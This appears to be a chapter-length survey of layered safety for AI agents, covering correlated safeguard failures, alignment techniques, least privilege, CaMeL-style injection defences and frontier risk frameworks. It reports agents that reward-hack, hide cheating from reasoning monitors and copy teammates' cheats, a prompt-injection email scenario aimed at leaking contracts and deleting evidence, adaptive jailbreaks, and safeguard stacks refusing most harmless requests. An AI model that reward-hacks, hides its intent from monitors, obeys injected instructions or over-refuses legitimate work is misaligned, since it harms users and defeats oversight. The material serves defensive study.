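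The strongest result, that rules and judges fail nearly independently, also needs some caution. Yang built the rule system, and all three parts of the main collection came from the same project. The developers had tuned the rules on one part and patched them after testing on another. A planned statistical test detected no correlation but did not establish independence. When Yang tried 558 risky commands from another team's collection, every layer missed most of them, and the rule-and-judge pairs' misses fell about halfway between complete overlap and independence.

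During data collection, the provider used an older version of the model to answer 50 of the 112 batches meant for one Claude judge, which appears in both rows of the table. Yang repeated the collection with the model versions held fixed. Some separate miss rates changed a good deal, but the gap between rule pairs and judge pairs remained, which makes the gap more credible than any single percentage. The gap was still measured on a fixed set of written test cases, with nobody adapting their actions to get past the layers.

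### Seven alignment techniques and their shared weaknesses

Yang could count misses because the test actions had labels. Nobody has a comparable record of how alignment training fails in a system much more capable than today's. Dung and Mai therefore compared techniques by reasoning about the conditions in which each might fail. They chose seven general conditions:

- **Cost:** developers will not, or cannot, accept the expense or loss of performance.
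- **Capability jumps:** systems become extremely capable, or improve very suddenly.
- **Deception:** a model learns early in training to pretend that it is aligned.
- **Collusion:** AI systems that should check one another cooperate against their overseers.
- **Emergent misalignment:** training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave much more widely.
- **Hard evaluation:** judging an answer is not much easier than producing it.
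- **Bad generalisation:** good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations.

The table gives their verdicts on the seven techniques.

| Technique | How it works | Where it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate answers, and training reinforces the ones they prefer | All except cost and collusion |
| AI feedback | A model rates answers against written principles | All except cost |
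| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A weaker supervisor trains a more capable model | All except cost |
| Debate | Two models argue opposite sides before a human judge | All except deception; cost unclear |
| Representation engineering | Developers find and change internal patterns linked to ideas such as honesty | Deception, bad generalisation |
| Scientist AI | A system explains and predicts without pursuing goals | Cost; capability jumps and collusion unclear |
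| Iterated amplification | A person divides a task among weaker AIs, and training puts the combined skill into a stronger one | Cost, bad generalisation |

Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation fit easily into current training, but they share five of the seven conditions. Dung and Mai conclude that relying only on these techniques carries high risk. They favour research on techniques with unusual weaknesses, even if those techniques fail more often on their own. For the same reason, Yang's weak blocklist could add more than a better set of rules. Dung and Mai also suggest combining debate with representation engineering, because the two share only one definite weakness in the table, bad generalisation.

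This kind of analysis can identify a common cause of failure before it does any harm. For example, human feedback depends on people recognising a good answer. Debate is meant to make that easier, but a person still picks the winner, so both methods could fail on subjects beyond human understanding. A developer who used both would at least know to test for this.

But we cannot calculate φ from the table, because it doesn't include how likely each condition is or how often each technique fails when the condition occurs. Counting shared weaknesses treats them all alike, yet two techniques that share five very unlikely weaknesses might be a better pair than two that share one likely weakness. Cost also differs from the other conditions in the list, because it is mostly a reason for developers not to adopt a technique, whereas the others could make a technique fail after they have adopted it.

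Some of the verdicts are also unsettled. In their table, Dung and Mai don't count deception or collusion as weaknesses of iterated amplification, but in the text they say that the AIs working on its separate subtasks may be prone to both. They recommend the technique partly because it is among those with the fewest weaknesses, but adding these two would bring its total to four and take it out of that group. They describe the analysis as exploratory and ask for empirical work.

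All seven techniques that Dung and Mai examine aim to make the model itself safe, so they belong to the alignment layer of a stack like OpenAI's. Dung and Mai deliberately left out monitoring and other controls that limit the harm from a misaligned model, though they regard these as promising additions. Their findings are a reason not to count three kinds of feedback training as three layers, but the findings do not show that a sandbox would fail along with the training.

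### How layers become linked during training and use

Safety layers can lose their independence when one changes the evidence another relies on. OpenAI's monitors, for example, rely partly on a model's written reasoning, while its alignment training discourages reward hacking. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) cites an experiment by Bowen Baker and colleagues in which two such safeguards worked against each other. A monitor that read the agents' reasoning could detect cheating in coding tasks. When the researchers made the monitor's verdict part of the training reward, agents under strong training pressure kept cheating and wrote reasoning that hid their intention.

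If training penalises a model for reasoning about cheating, the model can score better by either not cheating or not writing about it. If it keeps cheating but stops writing about it, a monitor that reads the reasoning is less likely to catch the cheating that training failed to remove. The results will also look better, because the monitor will report less cheating.

Keeping the model's reasoning out of the reward may not prevent concealment. Vaid also cites a result in which another team penalised only the model's final actions, but concealment still appeared and carried over to new tasks. A developer therefore has to keep testing whether the monitor works, even if nobody has trained the model against it directly.

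Vaid's own experiments show that agents can become linked without further training. Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade cheating and told agents to report any task they could not complete as specified. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents in total, most of which used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

When working alone, 7% of agents cheated. In teams, each agent could read a record of its teammates' earlier submissions. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those whose record contained only honest work.

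This matters to any developer who uses several agents to check or repeat one another's work. Suppose a bad result gets through only if five agents all cheat. If each cheats independently 7% of the time, the chance of that is about two in a million. If all five have read the same accepted cheat and each then cheats 94% of the time, the chance is about 73%, so they provide almost no protection.

A reviewer can reject almost every cheat and still not stop cheating from spreading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. But the rejected code stayed in the shared record, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw it then cheated themselves. Measuring only the reviewer's accuracy would not have revealed this spread.

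The timing of warnings also mattered. After a warning from an honest agent, 20% of agents still cheated when the record did not mark the cheat as accepted, compared with 82% when it did. Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests and sending warnings before acceptance. Removing rejected cheats from the record is an obvious further step, but Vaid did not test it.

Cheating also spread through larger groups. Vaid built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. The share of cheating agents rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When honest agents posted warnings, 12% of agents were cheating after three rounds.

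The effect did not appear in every model or on every problem. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. But another team found that the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so Claude models as a group are not immune. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. The results show that cheating can spread this way, but not how often it does in ordinary work.

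### When an attacker looks for the overlap

The arithmetic so far applies to harmful actions that arrive by chance or come from a fixed test set, but an intelligent adversary can choose the action. Critics of correlation studies object that such an adversary will make the layers' failures coincide even if they are uncorrelated in ordinary use. If two layers each miss 10% of actions and only 1% get past both, the attacker will look for actions in that 1%. Yang accepts the point and warns developers not to treat an n near 2 as protection against an attack aimed at the actions that every layer misses.

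*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) tested a stack of seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small and weakly aligned open model from 2023. The safeguards included text filters, activation probes and a *guard model*, a separate model trained to recognise harmful requests and answers. An automated attack tried to make Vicuna answer 100 harmful requests, adapting its prompts to whichever safeguard it faced.

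The attack succeeded 74% of the time without any safeguard and 3% of the time with the guard model. Another safeguard, which runs altered copies of the prompt and takes a vote, reduced the success rate from 74% to 65%. The remaining five made no measurable difference. One text filter stopped none of this attack's prompts, although it had stopped every prompt from a different kind of attack.

The guard model was so much stronger than the rest that Alotaibi and Ahmed also tested the other six safeguards without it. The attack got through all six 57% of the time, compared with 65% for the best of them alone. Multiplying the six separate success rates would give about 14%. That estimate is too low partly because the attack fails against the bare model about a quarter of the time. Even a safeguard that does nothing would therefore appear to miss only 74% of attacks, and multiplying the rates counts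 the model's own refusals once for each safeguard. Alotaibi and Ahmed also tested four pairs of safeguards, and no pair did better than its stronger member alone.

Yang relied on an earlier version of this study, which reported correlations of 0.30 to 0.75 between pairs of safeguards. That version described the safeguards as failing on the same inputs, although the attack had used different prompts against each one. It also let the searches share random numbers, which could make two safeguards look more alike than they were. In the revised version, two separate attacks on the model with no safeguards had a correlation of 0.62, and no pair of safeguards clearly exceeded that. Much of the apparent overlap arose because some harmful requests are easier to get answered than others, whatever the safeguard. Yang noted that the judges' correlations matched those in the earlier version, but given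 the revised results, the match is weak support for a shared flaw in the judges.

The adversary objection is right about what an average miss rate can show, but correlation between the layers' failures still matters. An attacker who finds a weakness that two layers share can use it to defeat both. If the layers share no weakness, the attacker has to find a separate weakness in each, or an input that gets past both at once. Building layers differently can therefore make an attack harder without making it impossible.

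How much safety an extra layer adds depends on how different it is from the others. Six safeguards around Vicuna-7B seemed quite different, but together they lowered the attack's success rate by only 8 percentage points more than the best of them did alone. All six worked on the same prompt or on the same model's response to it. Cutting an agent off from the internet is more likely to add a different kind of layer, because persuasive text alone can't open a network connection. The attacker would also need a flaw in the isolation software, or someone willing to grant access. Neither Yang nor Alotaibi and Ahmed tested such a combination, so the point about isolation rests on engineering judgement.

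Making an attack take more effort also deters only attackers with limited time or attempts. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that the guard model's success depended on the kind of attack. A second kind, with about one thirtieth of the search budget, got past it 19% of the time, compared with 3% for the first. A layer that looks hard to defeat may therefore be easy to defeat with another method. Repeated attacks become less useful only if a monitor detects them and cuts off access.

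### What extra layers cost

Extra layers can also stop legitimate work, because any one of them can block a harmless action. Alotaibi and Ahmed's full stack of safeguards refused 83 of 100 harmless requests. When run separately, the safeguards refused only 60 of those requests between them. The other 23 refusals appeared only when the safeguards ran together, because some of them changed the prompt or the model's response, which altered the input to the others. On a set of 400 harmless requests, the full stack refused 398.

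Interference between safety layers can be harder to notice than a product that refuses nearly everything. *The Price of Safety* (2026) describes a test that stacked four defences around an agent's memory. One component could no longer reach the stored memories through the other defences, so it failed on every question. The researchers found the fault because it caused a crash, and they fixed it before the runs they reported. They noted that a silent failure could have been mistaken for a valid result.

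## Safety by design: limiting what an agent can reach and do

Unlike rules, judges and classifiers, a limit on what the agent can reach can stop a harmful action that has not been recognised as harmful.

Email is a hard case for such limits because an email agent must read text from strangers and write to other people. Suppose the owner of a small building firm asks an agent every morning to summarise the new mail and answer routine questions. The agent has her password, so it can search years of mail, open the firm's cloud drive, write to anyone and delete messages. One morning, an email that looks like a delivery notice contains a prompt injection with instructions to send the client contracts to an outside address, then delete both the notice and the sent copy. If the agent obeys, an outsider has the contracts and the owner reads a summary that seems complete.

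### Least privilege

*Least privilege* means giving each part of a system only the access its task needs. The developer lists the actions the task requires, removes any tool those actions don't need, and restricts the rest, for example to certain folders or recipients. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) adds that an agent should give up each permission as soon as it finishes the subtask that needed it. The software that runs the tools must enforce these limits.

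The builder's agent needs to read new mail and send replies. Without access to the drive, the old mail and the delete function, it cannot reach the stored contracts or hide what it did, but it also cannot check last year's price when a supplier asks. It can still leak anything in that morning's mail. Allowing it to write only to people who have written first does not prevent this, because the attacker has written first. Limiting it to a list of known contacts would help, but then it could not answer new customers.

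*Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) measured the effect of least privilege on AgentDojo, a benchmark that gives agents everyday tasks in simulated applications and plants prompt injections in what they read. seL4, a small operating-system kernel (the core program that controls what other programs can access), enforced the limits. The model, GPT-4o mini, always saw the full list of functions, but in one condition the kernel let it call only those the task needed. On banking and Slack tasks, attacks succeeded 6–7% of the time with this narrow access, compared with 46–49% with full access. The attacks that still succeeded presumably used functions the task required.

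GPT-4o mini is an old model, and newer ones can be harder to mislead. In a small test in *aiAuthZ* (2026), with 20 banking cases per condition, two current models resisted every attack without any added defence, so a rule that allowed payments only to known payees stopped no additional attacks. The rule blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee, and the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 100% to 80%. The builder's list of known contacts would likewise block legitimate first contact with someone new.

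### Separate, short-lived credentials

A password often gives access to more than a task requires. The builder's password also opens her drive and calendar, and her inbox receives the links that reset her other passwords. It is safer to give the agent its own identity and a token, which is a temporary digital key. The token lets the agent only read new mail and send replies, and it expires after, say, half an hour. The mail tool can fetch the token from a vault when needed, so the model never sees it and a prompt injection cannot make the model reveal it.

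The mail may also contain secrets. Kim and colleagues describe how Skyvern, an open-source web agent, replaces one-time passwords with placeholders before the text reaches the model, and restores them only in the login form. Skyvern recognises these passwords by their pattern, so it misses some and does not cover other kinds of secret.

With a separate identity, the logs show which actions were the agent's, and the owner can cancel its access without losing her own. But an attacker can still use an injection to misuse the token until it expires, and a long job may fail if the token expires partway through. Practice also falls short of the design, as Kim and colleagues found that many agent frameworks tell developers to store keys unencrypted.

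### Separating reading from acting

Even with these limits, a single model both reads mail from strangers and decides what to send. *Privilege separation* divides these two jobs. *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (2026) tested a simple version on OpenClaw, an open-source agent. One agent read the untrusted content and passed a summary to a second, which held the dangerous tools. Separation alone improved protection 323-fold, and requiring a fixed format for the summary reduced successful attacks to zero. The second agent did not act on the 63.7% of injections that still reached the summaries, but the test did not include attackers who adapt their wording to survive the summary.

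CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), keeps untrusted text away from the planning model altogether. *CaMeLoT* (2026) and *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describe the steps:

1. A privileged model reads only the user's request and writes a plan for it as a short program.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
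3. When the plan needs something from untrusted text, such as a date in an email, a second, quarantined model extracts it. This model has no tools.
4. The interpreter labels every value with its source and the people who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, a policy written in ordinary code checks the call and the labels, and allows or denies it.

Suppose the owner asks the agent to find the delivery date in the timber supplier's email and reply to confirm it. The plan has three steps: find the message, extract the date and send the reply. An email can't add another step because the planner never reads emails. However, a hostile message could still make the quarantined model return a false date.

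The labels are needed when the plan takes a value from an email. If the owner wants a contract sent to the address in the architect's latest message, a forged message could supply the attacker's address, and even a correct plan would send the contract to the wrong person. But the interpreter has a record that the address came from an email and is not among the contract's permitted readers, so the policy can block the call.

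CaMeL's drawback is that the planner must work out the steps without seeing the mail, so it can't carry out an instruction like "Do whatever the customers ask". *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) examined such cases and reports that four independent designs of this type left nearly the same few attacks unresolved. In one, the user asked the agent to make a payment as a document directs. Because the user asked the agent to follow the document, knowing that an instruction came from the document isn't enough to decide whether to obey it.

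### What the separation costs in completed tasks

*SecureClaw* (2026) compared three designs on AgentDojo. Progent checks every tool call against fixed rules about tools and their arguments. SecureClaw, the paper's proposed design, lets the agent keep choosing its next action after each result, as an ordinary agent does.

| Design | Successful attacks, of 629 | Ordinary tasks completed, of 97 | Tasks completed under attack, of 629 |
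|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | 0 | 29 (30%) | 195 (31%) |
| Progent | 24 (3.8%) | 59 (61%) | 337 (54%) |
| SecureClaw | 4 (0.6%) | 59 (61%) | 356 (57%) |

CaMeL stopped every attack but completed half as many ordinary tasks as the other systems. These figures come from a competitor, whose researchers had to adapt both rival systems to run them. An undefended agent also fails some tasks, so the limits did not cause all of the failures.

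Other assessments of CaMeL differ mainly on how much it reduces an agent's usefulness. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends the design to groups of agents, calls the reduction comparatively modest. *AutoDojo* (2026) found CaMeL the most effective defence overall, but on four of five models it also reduced the completion of ordinary tasks more than any other defence. *The LLMbda Calculus* reports that usefulness collapsed when the policies were on. With them off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against one model, so much of the protection came from the policies.

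Progent appears to interfere less with ordinary tasks in its developers' own evaluation, which *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) cites. With GPT-4o, attack success fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, while completion of ordinary tasks fell only from 79.4% to 76.3%. Task completion under attack rose from 54.0% to 61.3%, probably because injections no longer diverted the agent from its task.

Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how common attacks are. Suppose one task in a thousand contains an injection. Over 1,000 tasks, Progent would cause about 31 extra failures and prevent about 0.39 successful attacks, which is about 80 failed tasks for each attack prevented. The builder might accept this, since a failed task wastes a few minutes of her time and a leaked contract could lose her a client. Moving from Progent to CaMeL would cause about 8,000 more failed tasks for each further attack prevented,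 based on the figures in the table.

This second figure is probably too high, because AgentDojo's attacks are fixed. *AutoDojo* generates new injections in response to each defence, and some of them defeated defences of this kind. If adaptive attackers beat Progent more than 3.8% of the time, CaMeL's extra protection is worth more.

*INFUSE* (2026) found much less benefit when it adapted Progent and a CaMeL-style control to agents that work through a shell, the command line of a computer. In nine of ten comparisons, the controls did not measurably reduce attacks, and on three of the four models with usefulness data, Progent cut completed tasks by 64–75%. The results apply only to these adaptations, but they have a plausible general explanation. A shell is a single tool that can do almost anything, so a rule about tools limits the agent less than it does in AgentDojo, where each tool does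 one narrow thing.

Newer designs try to recover some of the lost usefulness or extend the protection. In *Twin Agent* (2026), one agent explores the untrusted material and can send only short hints to the agent that acts. The developer sets the balance between usefulness and protection by choosing the size of the hints, but gives up CaMeL's stronger guarantees. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applies CaMeL's approach to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The defence added 1.88 times as many tokens as the undefended agent used, and attacks that falsified what was on the screen still succeeded.

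### Sandboxes and network limits

Agents that open attachments or run programs also need a sandbox. The builder's agent could open each attached spreadsheet in a temporary environment with no network connection and no other files. A malicious attachment could then damage only that environment, which the software deletes afterwards. Without a network connection, the agent could no longer look up a parcel on the courier's website.

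A network limit cannot protect against misuse of a channel that the agent needs. Chu describes an incident in which a compromised tool server connected to Postmark, an email service, secretly copied users' outgoing mail to an attacker for an extended period. A rule allowing connections only to mail servers would have let the copies through. Checking the recipients before calling the tool might not have helped either, because the compromised server handled the message after that check. The check has to come after the last component that could change the message, for instance on the firm's own mail server.

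Tool servers need their own limits. Chu cites a preliminary study of servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. A third of the servers studied allowed unrestricted outbound network access while a tool was running.

### Reversible actions and confirmation

Developers can make many actions reversible. A delete function can move messages to a bin for 30 days, an editor can keep old versions, and an outbox can hold each email for ten minutes. Qi and colleagues list this kind of rollback as one of an agent's basic safeguards. If an action cannot be undone, the software should wait for a person to confirm it.

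The more actions are reversible, the fewer the owner has to confirm. Suppose the agent writes 40 replies in a morning, and three of them have attachments or go to new addresses. Approving all 40 might take the owner almost as long as writing them. Approving only those three still saves her most of that time and gives her a chance to catch the contracts, though she would miss a false statement in one of the other 37.

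Kim and colleagues warn that frequent approval requests tire people, who then approve risky actions without thinking. Each request should show the recipient and attachments as the mail software has recorded them, because an injection may have influenced the model's description. Kim and colleagues also examined a vulnerability in AutoGPT, an open-source agent, through which hostile web content could change what the operator saw on the screen and so lead them to approve a harmful action.

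### Stopping when a control is unavailable

All of these limits depend on software that can crash. A fail-safe default blocks an action when a check returns no result, as OpenAI's Control Room does. If the recipient check does not respond, the mail tool holds the reply. An expired token stays expired, and a newly installed tool starts with no permissions.

While the check is down, the builder's customers wait for answers, but the agent can still summarise mail and write drafts because neither task sends anything out of the mailbox. An attacker who can crash the check can also stop the replies, which is annoying but much better than a leak. However, an agent that halts halfway through moving a database may leave both copies unusable, so the developer also has to decide where it can stop safely.

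With all these measures in place, the delivery notice can no longer make the agent send out the stored contracts or destroy the evidence. The notice can still make the agent put a false date in the summary or a misleading sentence in a reply to a known customer, because the limits control where information goes but do not check whether it is true.

### OpenAI's offline training environment

In October 2026 OpenAI applied the same approach to its own research. *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed live web access from all training of its most advanced models. The models now search and browse a stored copy of the web. This is substitution in the hierarchy of controls. A model can still practise finding and reading pages, but it cannot log in to a site, post anything or attack a server, because the stored copy has no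 server behind it.

A page in the stored copy can still contain a prompt injection, although an agent that obeys it has far fewer ways to do damage outside. The isolation is also incomplete because OpenAI's tests still need some outside connections to run and to let staff watch them. OpenAI's own agents found flaws in the new barriers, and the company expects future models to find others.

OpenAI has not published a total cost for the change, but some of the delays and computing involved are public. After the isolation failure in September, it stopped its most advanced training for 11 days. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, a Reuters report published by KSL, says the halt also covered evaluations of the most capable models. OpenAI then used hundreds of billions of tokens to test the new environment. Even before the September failure, OpenAI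 had written that its stricter security since July had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and many projects were still waiting to move to safer systems.

Training on a stored web may also limit what the models learn. It has no live services that respond to actions, so a model could first encounter them when staff begin using it for real work, with far more access. OpenAI evidently thinks the tradeoff is worthwhile for now, and says the rule will stay until better safeguards are in place. Anthropic made a similar change on 9 October, cutting live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

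### Which limits deployed agents have

Few products document comparable limits. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, examined 30 widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025:

| Measure | Agents, of 30 |
|---|---|
| Documented way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| Documented sandbox or virtual machine | 9 |
| Documented limits on tools and their permissions | 8 |
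| Documented defence against prompt injection | 7 |
| No documented guardrails at all | 9 |

Staufer and colleagues used public documents and correspondence with developers and did not test the products, so some agents may have undisclosed limits. Customers still cannot rely on safeguards they do not know about. Platforms on which businesses build their own agents often leave the choice of safeguards to the customer. The developers of seven of the 13 platforms described optional guardrails but no sandboxing or containment.

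The agents also differed in when they asked users to confirm an action. Some coding agents asked before editing files or running commands, and some browser agents asked only before steps such as payments. Two of the five browser agents gave users no easy way to intervene once a task had begun.

Kim and colleagues looked more closely at six open-source agents. None tracked the flow of information as CaMeL does, and none gave the agent a properly managed identity of its own. Two of the six separated privileges between agents. All three coding agents asked people to approve sensitive actions, but none of the three web agents did, although web agents read far more untrusted text. The developers are still changing these products, so the details may be out of date.

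Research on defences also has gaps. Chu sorted 116 papers by the part of the system they concern and by how long an attack takes to unfold. Seven of the 28 combinations had no published defence, and three of those already had documented attacks. These were slow or dormant attacks on tools, on groups of agents, and on the wider supply of shared components. One person did all the sorting, so the exact counts are uncertain.

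None of the ten security benchmarks in Chu's survey, including AgentDojo, tested attacks that carry over from one session to the next, so CaMeL's perfect score on AgentDojo doesn't cover them. If the builder's agent has a long-term memory, a hostile email could plant a false note there that the architect has a new address. Weeks later, the agent might treat the note as something the owner had told it. To prevent this, a design like CaMeL would have to store the label with the note.

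### Why permissions creep back

The main objection to tight limits is that people will not keep them. The builder may give the agent access to the drive on Monday so that it can check a price, and add a new customer to the contact list on Tuesday. By Friday she may be tired of the requests and choose "allow always". She notices every task that a limit blocks but may see no sign of the attacks it prevents. Kim and colleagues report that even technical users grant excessive privileges because the settings are so complicated. Hardly anyone would keep a control that reduced the number of completed tasks by two thirds, as Progent did in the shell tests.

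One safeguard is to make permissions easier to remove than to add. Progent uses a solver, a program that checks logical formulas, to examine every change to its rules. It can reduce the set of permitted actions automatically but needs approval to expand it. Permissions can also be temporary, so that they expire without anyone having to remove them. Neither measure helps much if the owner approves every request.

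The limits are also worth keeping because a simple limiter is easier to vouch for than a learned model, which is the safety-engineering argument behind Bloomfield and Rushby's simple guards. An engineer can read a rule that permits email only to listed addresses, test each of its branches, and perhaps prove that it works, but nobody can do the same for a model's response to every possible email. The evidence for the rule also remains valid when the developer installs a new model, whereas tests of the model's behaviour must be repeated.

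*AutoDojo* gives this argument some experimental support. Its adaptive attacks generally worked better against defences that relied on a learned model while the agent was running. Rewording an injection does not get it past a system that tracks the flow of information, if the system's policies are correct.

That proviso matters because people write the policies. AutoGPT's developers responded to one vulnerability by adding a list of permitted commands, but Kim and colleagues found that the check was still incomplete. A simple rule is also limited in what it can guarantee. The contact list can ensure that no email goes to a stranger, but not that an email to a customer is true. Limiters make sense where a simple rule describes most of the harm, as with payments or network access, with the rest left to monitors and people.

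A tightly limited agent does not always need constant supervision. By default, the version of Codex that Kim and colleagues examined runs commands in a sandbox with no network access and asks the user only when a command needs to run outside it. A coding agent can therefore make hundreds of changes to a copy of a program without interruption, and a person can check the result before it replaces the original. An email agent benefits less from a sandbox because most of its useful work is sending messages.

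## Risk assessment across the lifecycle and the decision to proceed

Limits and monitors cost money and reduce the number of tasks a model completes, so a developer has to decide how much protection each model needs. That depends on what the model could do if the protection failed. Risk assessment is the procedure for finding this out, and it ends with a decision to continue, add safeguards first, or stop.

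Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, adapted the method from industries such as aviation and nuclear power for SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management. Broken into steps, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Identify the hazards.
2. Model how each hazard could lead to harm.
3. Estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be.
4. Set thresholds, and the safeguards that each threshold requires.
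5. Measure the model and its safeguards.
6. Decide whether to proceed.
7. Reassess when the model, its tools or its users change.

### From a hazard to a threshold

Many hazards are already described in the research literature. Campos and colleagues would let a developer drop a known risk only if scientists agree that it is negligible or unlikely to apply to the model. To find unknown hazards, they recommend open-ended red teaming, in which testers explore the system without a fixed list of categories. In one of their examples, a model that can read very long documents could pick up dangerous biological knowledge from material supplied during use. An assessor who considered only the model's training would miss this risk.

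The next step is to write out how a hazard could become harm. In a cyberattack, a criminal group might gain access to a model, get past its refusals, use it to find a flaw in a company's software, turn the flaw into a working attack, and break in. The chance of each step is easier to estimate than the chance of the whole event. Nuclear engineers use event trees to trace such chains forward from a failure to its possible consequences, and fault trees to trace them backward from an accident to its possible causes.

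A risk estimate is useful only if the developer has decided how much risk is too much, a limit that Campos and colleagues call the *risk tolerance*. US aviation rules allow less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Nobody can estimate AI risks that precisely, so Campos and colleagues suggest describing a scenario and limiting its probability. For example, a developer might accept at most a 10% chance per year that its model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. They found no AI developer that had set an explicit tolerance. A developer without an explicit tolerance still accepts some level of risk when it chooses its safeguards, but outsiders cannot tell what that level is.

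The risk tolerance then has to be translated into quantities staff can measure. A *key risk indicator* is a proxy for the danger, such as a model's score on a set of hacking tasks. A *key control indicator* is a proxy for the quality of the safeguards, such as their miss rate. The tolerance and the risk indicator together determine how good the safeguards must be.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 50 criminal groups a year try to use a model for a major attack, and that a group succeeds 10% of the time if it gets the model's help. If the safeguards fail to stop a share *m* of the groups, then:

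expected successful attacks per year = 50 × *m* × 0.10 = 5*m*

A tolerance of 0.1 attacks per year requires a miss rate of at most 2%. If a more capable model raises the groups' success rate to 40%, the miss rate can be at most 0.5%. Unchanged safeguards that just met the 2% limit would then allow four times the tolerated number of attacks.

Campos and colleagues say that a developer that cannot reach the required level must pause development until it can. They add that few measures exist against the most serious risks. Developers therefore often have to control these risks by limiting the model's capabilities.

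The hard part is replacing invented figures with credible ones. Campos and colleagues suggest structured surveys of experts, who might be asked which hacking tasks a model would have to complete before it raised a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large US company by ten percentage points. Those tasks would form a benchmark tied to a real-world risk. The link between the score and the harm would still be expert opinion, but others could examine it.

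Before the final training run, developers can model the risks, set the risk tolerance and thresholds, and predict which safeguards they will need. After that, they mainly have to measure the model and look for hazards they missed. If they leave the earlier work until then, they may find out that a safeguard is inadequate only when the model is finished and people want to release it.

### How OpenAI assesses the risk of cyberattacks

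OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) addresses risks of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

OpenAI tracks only capabilities it can measure. It places several abilities that matter for agents in research categories, which still need work. These include carrying out a long series of actions without human direction and undermining safeguards. Some of the most worrying abilities of agents therefore have no High or Critical thresholds of their own.

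Cybersecurity has both thresholds. A *zero-day* is a software flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about, so no fix exists.

| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | Automate whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or find and exploit flaws that matter in practice | Find and exploit zero-days in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
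| Harm OpenAI fears | A large increase in existing kinds of attack | A catastrophe caused by a single actor, for example through military or industrial systems |
| Required response | Security controls; misuse safeguards before public release; misalignment safeguards before large-scale internal use | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |

OpenAI also considers what happens if the model itself is the attacker. A model that is good at hacking and can work for a long time without direction might get past its own sandbox or monitors, and OpenAI could then lose its ability to track and limit every other risk. In safety engineering terms, one capability would be a common cause of failure for several layers of defence.

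OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, recommends the safeguards. The company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision. Campos and colleagues also want board oversight, but they would make one person responsible for each risk and add an audit team that is protected from peer pressure and can challenge decisions.

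OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company meets its legal duties. It covers smaller disasters, including a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. It also adds harmful manipulation and loss of control as risk categories. The top two of its three cyberattack tiers closely match the High and Critical thresholds.

Under this framework, OpenAI may accept *residual risk*, the risk that remains after it has added safeguards. It must document why the risk is acceptable and which foreseeable changes could invalidate that reasoning. For example, it might accept a coding agent's risk on the assumption that the agent has no internet access. Anyone who later proposes connecting it to the internet would then know that the assessment must be repeated. The framework does not set a numerical threshold for acceptable risk.

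OpenAI treats a test result as a lower bound on what a model can do, because users may find better tools or methods than the testers had. It also says it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out. This practice reverses the usual burden of proof and mattered a great deal for Astra.

### When an assessment starts and when it is repeated

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI evaluation organisation METR, lists the timing of evaluations among the elements companies' policies share. The policies differ in what triggers an assessment. OpenAI's main trigger is a planned deployment. According to the essay *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the company's framework also covers agents that only staff will use, if they are substantially more capable than existing systems.

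Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 required a full assessment after a fourfold increase in *effective compute*, which is roughly the computing power used for training, adjusted for better methods, or after six months of other improvements had accumulated. The February 2026 version relies more on risk reports, published every three to six months.

Google DeepMind began with a similar rule. In its Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024, it aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning, or further training. Later versions use early-warning tests, meant to raise an alert before a model reaches a dangerous level of capability. Both companies revise these documents often, so the details may have changed again.

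It makes sense to combine several triggers for risk assessment. A rule based on compute could miss an agent that became more dangerous because someone gave it better tools, and a rule based on deployment could miss a training run that went wrong. Regular reports would eventually cover both, but perhaps months late.

OpenAI has committed under EU rules to consider at least every six months whether the risk reports for its most capable models need updating, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. It must also revise a report if further training changes the model's capabilities or if new integrations increase the risk. The integration condition is important for agents because connecting an agent to a company's payment system changes the harm it can cause, even if the model stays the same.

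### Why public release is too late

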